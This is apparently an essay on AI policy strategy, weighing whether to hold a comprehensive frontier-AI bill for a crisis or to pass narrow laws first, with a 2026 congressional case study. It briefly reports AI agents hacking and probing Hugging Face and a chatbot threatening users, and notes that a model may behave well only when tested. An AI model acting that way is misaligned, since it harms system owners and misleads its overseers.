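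The historical cases only partly support Leicht here. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and it became the model for an international association after Chernobyl seven years later. The Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012 led to the creation of Everytown for Gun Safety, which spent heavily on state elections. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in 2020 states passed 42 laws that tightened gun controls and 14 that loosened them. Those counts cannot separate the effect of organising from that of Democratic gains in state legislatures, though winning seats was one of Everytown's aims. Still, they show that a side that loses the argument after one shock can win it after the next.

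### Acting before attention fades

Public attention after a disaster drops very quickly at first. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, tracked daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. They modelled the views t days after the peak, as a share of the peak, with the formula

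S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

The first term describes people with a passing interest, and the second describes people who stay interested longer. C₁ and C₂ set the size of each group's contribution. β was typically about 0.4 a day, so passing interest halves in less than two days. The second term becomes the larger one after 10 or 11 days. With α at about 0.3, this remaining interest falls by only half between day 10 and day 100.

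Studies of other events found similar patterns, with some large exceptions. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020), which measured how long people used the hashtags for particular storms, found that most hurricanes received 90% of their attention within one to four days. Harvey took 15 days to reach that share, and Maria, which left a prolonged crisis behind it, took 175. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* (2022) found that attention returned to roughly its earlier level within three weeks of the Brussels attack of 2016 and the London Bridge attack of 2017, but not after the Paris attacks of 2015.

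Congress took between 18 days and 22 months to pass the crisis laws described earlier, so most of them became law long after the first surge of interest would have ended. Web traffic is therefore a poor guide to how long a window stays open. Committees can keep a subject on the agenda with hearings, and a second shock can renew interest in it. The Senate passed its version of Sarbanes-Oxley more than seven months after Enron's bankruptcy, but only three weeks after WorldCom disclosed its fraud. A long crisis or a series of scandals probably gives a comprehensive bill a better chance than one dramatic incident.

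Congress can also fail to act while people are still worried, as it did when Senate talks stalled in September 2026. If it does act, it may choose someone else's bill, since companies, committee chairs and rival advocates can use the same months to write their own.

### When the window opens too early

A window may also open before anyone knows what the law should require. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Policymakers suddenly wanted to hear about AI, but the models that advocates most feared did not yet exist. Advocates had to ask for rules against future systems that might help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, or deceive their users. Such rules would have burdened companies immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life.

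Leicht thinks the attempt did lasting damage. California's SB 1047 failed and left an opposition that knew its allies and its best arguments. Some policymakers also came to believe that AI-assisted bioweapons were a more pressing danger than the evidence then justified, and advocates lost credibility when tests suggested that models at the time offered little help with building such weapons. Leicht would have put more of the effort into government AI safety institutes, which attracted less opposition and could build expertise for the next window.

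Green-Lowe, by contrast, blames the lost opportunity of 2023 on advocates not having a bill ready. Both explanations could be right. A finished bill might have passed that spring, but its drafters would have had to guess which models to cover and which tests to require. If they had relied on a fixed threshold of computing power, as later bills did, Congress might already need to amend it.

Leicht's 2024 argument assumes that AI will become dangerous gradually, with medium-sized harms along the way that put regulation back on the agenda. Leicht acknowledges that the argument is weaker if capabilities jump suddenly. *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives several reasons why even gradual progress may not produce the harms needed to reopen the debate. Someone who accepts both essays should be reluctant to let an early window pass without getting anything from it, even if the time is wrong for a comprehensive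 law.

### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula shows how much these possible failures matter in combination. Suppose shocks arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, and a fraction u of them produce a usable window. Over T years, the expected number of usable windows is r × u × T. If the shocks are independent of one another, the chance of getting at least one usable window is

1 − exp(−ruT)

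Nobody has measured r or u for AI, so these values are only illustrative. Suppose a serious shock happens every two years on average (r = 0.5) and an advocate can wait four years (T = 4). People recognise AI as the cause with probability 0.6. If they do, they draw a lesson that supports the advocate's remedy with probability 0.5. Congress then acts in time with probability 0.3 and chooses the advocate's bill with probability 0.5. Multiplying the four probabilities gives u = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045.

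Over four years, the chance of at least one shock is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%, but the chance of a usable window is 1 − exp(−0.09), or about 9%. An advocate could therefore be right that a crisis is coming and still be very unlikely to get the bill passed. At these rates, the average wait for a usable window would be 44 years.

The table shows how the 9% would change if one of the links never failed and the others stayed the same.

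| Link | Assumed probability | Chance of a usable window in four years if this link never failed |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise AI as the cause | 0.6 | 14% |
| The lesson points to the advocate's remedy | 0.5 | 16% |
| Congress acts before attention fades | 0.3 | 26% |
| Congress chooses the advocate's bill | 0.5 | 16% |

Congress's ability to act in time matters most here because it is the weakest link. Advocates can also do the least about it, since it depends on elections, the 60-vote rule and the president. Doubling the number of shocks, to one a year, would raise the chance to only 16%. A bill that Congress was certain to choose once it acted would help the advocate at least as much.

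The formula treats each link's probability as conditional on the earlier links having held. Estimating the links separately and multiplying them can give a badly wrong answer, because the links are probably correlated. A very large and obvious disaster would be easier to trace to AI and would hold attention for longer. Suppose a quarter of shocks are of this kind, with link probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, while the rest have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are the same as before, but u rises to about 0.136 and the chance of a usable window in four years rises to 24%. Almost all of that chance comes from the largest disasters, which are also the most likely to leave too little time for a law to help.

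Correlation between the outcomes of successive shocks lowers the advocate's chance of getting a usable window. If the Senate lacks the votes after one incident, it may well lack them after another. In the extreme case, there is a 30% chance that Congress is willing to act on every suitable shock and a 70% chance that it will act on none. The chance of a usable window could then never exceed 30%, however long the advocate waited. The chance is also lower if, as Leicht claims, the first shock counts most. If only the first counted, the chance in the four-year example would fall from 9% to about 4%.

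### What preparation can change

Supporters of holding can reply that these probabilities are partly under their control, and that the same preparation improves several of them. Leicht agrees that advocates should prepare more, but also wants them to rely less on shocks. His recommendations include investing in ways to trace AI's role in crimes and disasters while people still care about the answer, and forming alliances with groups, such as unions, that would gain influence if the first shock concerned jobs. Elmore, who also has a moral objection to hoping for disasters, wants campaigners to give the public a general understanding of AI risk. Training people to expect one scenario could leave them unable to recognise a different one.

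Preparation could produce a large gain because the improvements multiply. If it raised the four probabilities in the example to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, u would rise from 0.045 to about 0.157. The chance of a usable window in four years would triple from 9% to 27% without a dramatic improvement in any single probability. The history of gun control since Sandy Hook gives this reply some support, since an organised movement was better able to use later shootings than its predecessors had been.

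Even so, the prepared advocate in this example would not get a usable window in almost three cases out of four. Some of the most useful preparation also depends on government. Private researchers can investigate an AI incident only if they hear about it and can get the relevant records, which a developer may not want to release. A law requiring incident reports would make it easier to recognise AI as the cause of a later disaster, so people holding a comprehensive bill for a crisis also have a reason to want at least that narrow law now.

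### Holding out against Nixon's health plan

American unions prepared thoroughly for national health insurance and then held out for a better opportunity. In late 1967 Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, asked Max Fine, a federal official who had worked on Medicare, to help run the campaign, which Reuther expected to take eight years. In *Interview with Max Fine* (2007), Fine describes how the unions recruited a committee of 100 prominent supporters, set up state committees, had experts draft a bill and chose Senator Edward Kennedy as its main sponsor. The unions believed a programme of this size needed four things at once: an active president, support from the responsible leaders in Congress, the backing of large national organisations, and voters who demanded it from their own representatives.

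President Nixon offered a different plan in 1971, and Kennedy attacked it as a gift to insurance companies. Nixon sent Congress a new version in February 1974 (Nixon 1974, *Nixon's Plan For Health Reform, In His Own Words*). It would have made employers insure their workers and extended coverage to almost everyone, mostly through private insurers. The unions wanted the government to provide the insurance.

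Kennedy could see that the unions' bill lacked the votes, and worked out a compromise with Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee responsible for taxes and health. He then met secretly with Nixon and the president's advisers. The popular version of the story, in which Kennedy simply refused Nixon's offer, leaves this out. The unions would not go along. Stuart Altman, who advised Nixon on health, recalled that they "were convinced that they would win the presidency in 1976", according to HuffPost's *When Kennedy Nearly Achieved The "Cause Of His Life"*. The historian Alvin Felzenberg told Mother Jones (2009) that Kennedy could have reached a deal but gave in to union pressure to wait for a new administration.

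The Democrats won in 1976, on the schedule Reuther had set. But Jimmy Carter preferred piecemeal health reform and did not make it a priority. Congress did not pass a law aimed at near-universal coverage until 2010, and that law, like Nixon's plan, relied on private insurers and employer requirements. Kennedy later said of Nixon's plan, "We should have jumped on that," according to History News Network.

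This regret may be overstated, because the deal might have collapsed even if the unions had supported it. Mills got a bill close to Nixon's plan through committee in 1974 by only 13 votes to 12, and would not take it to the full House without a larger majority. Doctors, small businesses and many conservatives also opposed a compromise. Nixon resigned in August, and Mills lost the chairmanship after a drunken scandal.

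Still, the unions were waiting for an election, which comes on a known date, and they got the result they wanted. Advocates who wait for an AI disaster don't know when it will come or who will be in power. But Nixon's plan would have covered almost everyone, which was most of what Kennedy wanted, while a law that protects whistleblowers would achieve far less of what a comprehensive AI bill would. So the episode is a stronger argument against rejecting a substantial compromise than against rejecting a narrow law.

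## What Congress did when alarm about AI rose in 2026

In September 2026, Congress had dozens of AI bills to choose from (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and the heads of several leading AI companies wanted the industry to slow down. Congress still passed no law on frontier AI before the midterm elections on 3 November. The episode is a useful test of the claims about policy windows, although the alarm came from warnings and hacking incidents rather than a disaster with many victims.

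### How the alarm built up

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company restricted access to it. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) began to cause trouble outside the companies that had built them. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In mid-September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed the site for weaknesses two months before the hack.

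These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. AI plainly caused them, but the damage was to computer systems, and the public learned some of the facts months late. Concern rose more sharply in early September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that the warnings revived existing bipartisan bills.

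On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that Congress should pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the window was open "for now" and that OpenAI would support serious proposals that it would not have designed itself. Lehane thought the greater risk was waiting too long to take a first step.

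OpenAI fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur. It had already published a blueprint for a federal framework, with common tests, independent assessments and incident-reporting rules, and it now offered that framework as the answer to the new alarm. The company also had a stake in the details. It wanted the requirements to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and it did not want safety rules used to restrict open models, which anyone can download.

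Lehane also endorsed four California bills. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, so at least one important participant changed its position without a catastrophe. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had never seen an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation. Such requests do not fit Coffee's account of reform, in which a small, well-organised industry is the main obstacle. But asking for regulation in general is easier than accepting a particular bill, and the companies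 never had to accept or reject a final text.

### What happened to the bills

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating the most likely bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* reported trouble in the negotiations (Gold, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had posted her concerns on X.

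Before their effort failed, the senators had agreed on a draft that included the duty of care, the power to block unsafe models, and a company's right to challenge a blocking decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

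Stan described the main dispute as one over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cantwell, who had given feedback in the past but had no seat in the current talks, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed what she called a light-touch approach. The question was central to the bill because if a company tests its own model and reports the results, a government with the power to block that model still depends on the company to know when to block it.

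The senators had also lost time. Cruz had scheduled a markup for before the August recess, then cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. When alarm peaked in September, they still had no published text. A bill still in negotiation is less useful in a crisis than a finished one, because outsiders cannot rally behind it and undecided members cannot study it.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did have a finished bill. It would have set up a programme at the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control. In mid-September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, but did not get one. In their letter, which Solender obtained, they cited the hacking incidents as proof that AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure" and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Hawley told Roll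 Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. He told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill by the usual process "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. His bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The companies, not the government, would have controlled the switch.

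Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, ended the attempt by objecting. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul thought such an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

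Paul's question about scope was reasonable, and a committee could have addressed it by amending the definition of an advanced model. Unanimous consent leaves little room for such amendments. The episode is also weak evidence of how much support a narrow AI law had, since one senator was enough to stop the bill.

On 29 September Everett and Gold reported that the talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said the senators still lacked bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

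### Which links held

People recognised AI as the cause more readily than Leicht had expected, which is one of the four links between a shock and a usable window for legislation. The agents belonged to a known company, and employees of the AI companies were raising the alarm. The lesson was less clear, as many members concluded that Congress should regulate frontier AI but disagreed about whether to require testing, a kill switch or a duty of care, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence.

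Congress did not act before the election, for more than one reason. Senate negotiators could not agree on terms. The Senate's leadership was not simply hostile, since Thune, who decided which bills reached the floor, was helping to write one. But he was unsure that the bill would get "any traction", and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no solution that would reach a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

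AI legislation faced a separate obstacle in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson controlled the schedule. Johnson argued that AI companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September. He thought a government moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Solender reported that Johnson planned no action on AI before the House left for a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which had lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because of its preemption clause, therefore had no prospect of a vote that autumn.

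President Trump was the third obstacle. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great power over the companies. Members of his party know that a president with these views may veto a bill.

Removing just one of these obstacles would probably not have produced a law. If Cantwell had accepted company testing, the bill would still have had to pass the House, where Speaker Johnson planned no action. The Senate would still have had no agreed text if Johnson had changed his mind. More prepared bills would have helped only in the Senate, and only if Democrats and Republicans had agreed in advance on who should test the models.

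Lehane was right that members were unusually ready to listen that September, but the people who controlled the agenda were not ready to act.

### The White House Accord

Some of the pressure led to voluntary commitments. On 15 September Johnson said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later, on the day news broke that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump and technology executives signed the commitments, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

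The White House set the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before those standards exist.

These steps resemble parts of the bills that Congress did not pass. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking an AI safety law, and no agency gains statutory power to block a model that does badly in an audit. Working auditors and written standards would still give Congress something to copy.

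The Accord could have ended the chance to pass legislation by letting Republicans say that the companies had agreed to act. Democrats still wanted a law, and by late November they were competing over plans for one. The Accord's effect on Republicans is harder to judge because the House was about to leave Washington anyway.

### The election and the lame duck

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would hold about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Jon Husted, whose optional data-centre charge had failed in the Senate in September, lost to Sherrod Brown.

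AI's part in the Democratic wave is uncertain. Mesa attributes the wave to the war with Iran, high prices and dissatisfaction with Trump, and polls during the campaign showed that the cost of living was voters' biggest concern. But *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both accounts can be true, because a voter worried about electricity bills might count data centres as a major factor without having any view on frontier AI. The exit polls are good evidence that AI had become a mainstream political issue, but much weaker evidence that voters wanted a particular safety law.

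By 5 December, Congress had produced little on AI in its lame-duck session apart from the energy and infrastructure package, which included a charge on data centres. The frontier AI bills were still in committee, with four weeks of the session left.

After the election, Democrats had less reason to accept a compromise on frontier AI, because they would control both chambers within two months. Many had voted to advance the data-centre package, but its text met their main demand. The senators negotiating over frontier AI had not settled the equivalent question of who would test the models.

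### Plans for January

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Johnson will no longer control the House schedule and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. The people who objected most to a weak bill in September will then have much more influence over which bills get a vote. They will still need Republican votes, even if every Democrat votes with them.

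| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Expected Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 | 13 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | about 255 | about 35 |

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, thought his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which would reduce each of the Senate figures by two. Democrats could also change the Senate's rules to end debate with fewer votes, but they cannot change the constitutional requirement for overriding a veto. A frontier AI law in 2027 or 2028 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or the support of a good number of Republicans to override his veto.

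Democrats started arguing about AI almost as soon as they won. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on 19 November, Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan that could start on the first day and would cover outside evaluation of AI models, cyberattacks and biological risks. He also wanted the Senate to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human control.

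Van Hollen answered with a version of the "do both" position, proposing immediate enforceable rules, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, while Congress developed a longer-term framework (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Schumer stayed on as leader and named the Democratic leadership team on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus, 2026, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*).

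Several members want a new committee. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee, and Van Hollen suggested a joint committee of both chambers. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are founding a caucus on AI safety that favours targeted measures over inaction or a ban.

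A committee with expert staff could keep AI on the agenda after public attention fades. But members could also spend the first months of the session arguing about its powers, and Kennedy had turned down Paul's study committee for much the same reason. In 2023, the last time Schumer led a Senate majority during a wave of concern about AI, the Senate did much of its work on the subject in private, which Hickok and Rotenberg consider a serious mistake. Public hearings at least leave a record that later drafters can use.

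Other AI matters will compete for Congress's time in the same weeks. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned inquiries into chips, data centres, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised in November a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Such inquiries could uncover wrongdoing but do little to settle how the government should test frontier models.

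Democrats also disagree about how ambitious to be. As early as June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group ready to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules. This division matters more now that Democrats have won the majority, because they can no longer blame Republican leaders for keeping bills off the floor. Public opinion will not settle the disagreement, since both groups can claim support from a Quinnipiac poll, cited by Newsweek, in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

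### How each side can read the episode

Supporters of holding a comprehensive bill can argue that the shock was too small. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," according to Stanciuc. In their view, the hacks and warnings alarmed specialists and many voters but did not make inaction politically dangerous for Johnson or Trump, as a disaster with identifiable victims might.

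Solender offers some support for this view by pointing to the Congress of 2021–22, which passed large bipartisan laws after the attack on the Capitol and during the pandemic. They included a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. But the first two mainly spent money, which is easier to agree on than new duties for a powerful industry. The infrastructure law also met needs that existed long before either crisis.

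A larger shock would probably get AI onto Congress's schedule, but legislators who share Johnson's worry about China might still draw the opposite lesson from it. The events of 2026 did not test this.

Supporters of passing narrow laws can point out that attention to AI rose very high without a catastrophe. They can also argue that Congress wasted that attention because senators could not settle for a first step, but the evidence for this is weaker. Kennedy's bill had a single requirement and fared no better than the broader ones. Nobody brought a truly modest measure on frontier AI, such as whistleblower protection, to a recorded vote in September, so nobody knows how many votes it would have received.

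The best case so far may be for holding out for a stronger bill without waiting for a disaster. Cantwell resisted weak terms in September, and by November an election had put her in line to chair the committee that would write the next bill. But she could not have known how large the Democratic victory would be, and a narrow defeat would have left her facing the same Republican leaders with less public attention to draw on. The unions that turned down Nixon's health plan also won the election they were waiting for. Whether Cantwell's choice was better than theirs depends on what Congress now passes.

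One failure should not change anyone's estimates very much. The earlier example assumed a 30% chance that Congress would act before attention faded. Suppose someone held that estimate as firmly as if Congress had acted in three of ten similar cases. If 2026 counts as an eleventh case and a failure, the estimate falls to 3/11, or about 27%, and the chance of a usable window within four years falls only from 8.6% to 7.9%. Someone less confident in the original estimate should revise it more. But 2026 also had an unusual president, an approaching election and a Speaker opposed to acting, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

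It is also too early to be sure that 2026 was a failure. If Congress took as long as it did over Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank, counting from early September 2026, it would pass a law in May 2027 or July 2028. Trump will still be president on both dates.

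## How a narrow law can prepare the way for a stronger one

Supporters of narrow laws say that a small law can make a larger one better and easier to pass in four ways. A government agency could gain staff and skill. Reports and whistleblowers could reveal dangerous behaviour. Auditors, companies and legislators could develop a stake in regulation. Officials could learn enough to aim later rules better. Each of these depends on things that a narrow law may not supply, such as money, access to models or someone to read the reports.

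### An agency that can test models

To test frontier AI, an agency needs a budget, a legal mandate and access to new models. By running the tests, the government gains people who understand the technology, secure ways to handle companies' secrets, and testing methods that a later law could make compulsory.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that building such an agency takes years, because experts are scarce and secure testing is hard to set up. They expect that a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will start too late for a proportionate response to work. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate later.

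Winter and Bullock want a government that can choose well, and they do not assume it will choose strict rules. They expect most of the preparation to be redundant if AI progress levels off, and they think an international ban on frontier development would be a bad policy. Supporters of a comprehensive bill, by contrast, are betting that a well-informed government will choose their bill.

The United States already has a small testing agency, and its recent history shows how this route can fail. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff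 at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, and members of Congress were asking why.

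In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a well-funded agency may still be unable to publish unfavourable findings.

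Congress could fix some of this with a narrow law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

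A statute would make the centre harder to abolish. But an authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend, and the money has to come from separate spending bills each year. A larger budget alone would also not let the centre demand a model from an unwilling company or publish results over the White House's objections. A law meant to build capacity for later would do more if it covered access and publication as well as money.

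### Reports that bring danger to light

For this route to work, a law must require companies to record and report what they find, and it must protect employees who speak up. Officials and the public then learn about dangerous behaviour that companies would rather keep quiet. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use that episode to argue that weak evidence about AI risk is partly a product of weak regulation. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive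 rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 process policies meant to produce evidence.

| Kind of policy | Policies | United States in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A public body | An institute to study risks, evaluate models and collect good practice | In place |
| Records that developers must make | Registration of models; basic specifications; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures | Partial proposals on registration and computing power, nothing on the rest |
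| Scrutiny of the records | Access for officials and, with redactions, the public; power for courts to compare a developer's records with its competitors' | None |
| Other sources of evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reporting | None |

The rules on scrutiny keep the records from becoming a formality. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, because the other side may use the document in court. If every developer must assess its risks in writing, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a court can see whether it took less care than its competitors.

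Industry may resist mild rules because it fears stricter ones will follow. Casper and colleagues reply that strict rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be shielded from information about the products it uses. Their answer is good on the merits, but in giving it they concede that companies have a reason to fight a reporting law harder than its small cost alone would warrant.

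The burden on developers would be small. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report safety-test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. By Winter and Bullock's estimate, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A statute would have stayed in force after the change of president, although the new administration could still have ignored the reports.

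Whistleblower protection would cover information that companies leave out of their reports. California's SB 53 protects frontier AI employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not qualify. A federal bill from Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would cover disclosures to the government about "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, even if the company broke no law.

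Some supporters of an international ban on superintelligent AI think whistleblower protection has almost no downside but expect it to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. They think less of incident reporting, because an incident may never happen, may go unnoticed, or may come too late. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities higher, but with a serious reservation. A model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test, and reports of good results could then falsely reassure people.

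In the earlier example of waiting for a crisis, people recognised AI as the cause of a shock with probability 0.6, and an advocate had an 8.6% chance of a usable window within four years. If a reporting law raised the probability of recognition to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the chance of a usable window would rise to 11.3%. That is a useful gain from a modest law, but most of the obstacles to a usable window would remain.

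Incident reports are also useful only if someone competent reads them. Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, some already go to state governments, but Winter and Bullock think those governments are poorly equipped to handle detailed confidential information. The testing centre would be the natural federal body to read the reports, but it has no permanent leader.

### People with a stake in the rules

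A law can also create its own supporters. If Congress required independent audits, auditing firms would hire staff and develop tools, and they would lose business if Congress repealed the requirement. A developer that had paid for its own audits would want competitors to pay too. Legislators who sponsored the law would want it to look like a success.

The best research on this comes from climate policy. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues argue that governments usually found it easier to start by supporting renewable energy than by charging for carbon emissions. A carbon price imposes visible costs on powerful industries and spreads its benefits thinly. Subsidies and renewable-energy quotas benefit particular companies, which then lobby for stronger climate policy. Most of the places they examined that had a carbon price had supported renewable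 energy first.

Michael Pahle, Meckling and colleagues developed the idea in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), using Germany and California as cases. They describe four barriers to strict policy: its cost, its effect on who wins and loses, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. An early policy prepares the way for a stricter one if it lowers one of these barriers. German subsidies, for instance, helped make solar panels cheap, which lowered the cost of cutting emissions for everyone. California's Air Resources Board had regulated air pollution since the 1960s, so the state had an experienced agency to run its carbon market when trading began in 2013.

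These studies show how sequencing can work, but not how often it does. Germany and California are leaders in climate policy, and a researcher who starts with leaders will miss places that took the first step and stopped. Australia adopted a renewable-energy target in 2001 and a carbon price in 2012, but repealed the carbon price two years later. It kept the renewable-energy target but later reduced it. The industry that an early policy creates may defend that policy without securing a stronger one. Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner also warned in 2017 that early beneficiaries can extract too much public money and lock in their own technologies.

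The early climate policies mostly gave companies money, while the narrow AI laws under discussion mostly give them duties. A whistleblower law creates no new industry, and an incident-reporting law creates very little. Mandatory audits would come closest to the climate pattern, but auditors paid by developers might prefer frequent, undemanding audits to a government inspector who could replace them. The climate precedent is therefore a reason to prefer narrow laws that pay for independent testing or require companies to buy it.

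### Rules aimed at the right target

California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a legal definition can go out of date. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock use this case to argue that a statute should let an agency define "frontier model", because an agency can update the definition faster than a legislature can.

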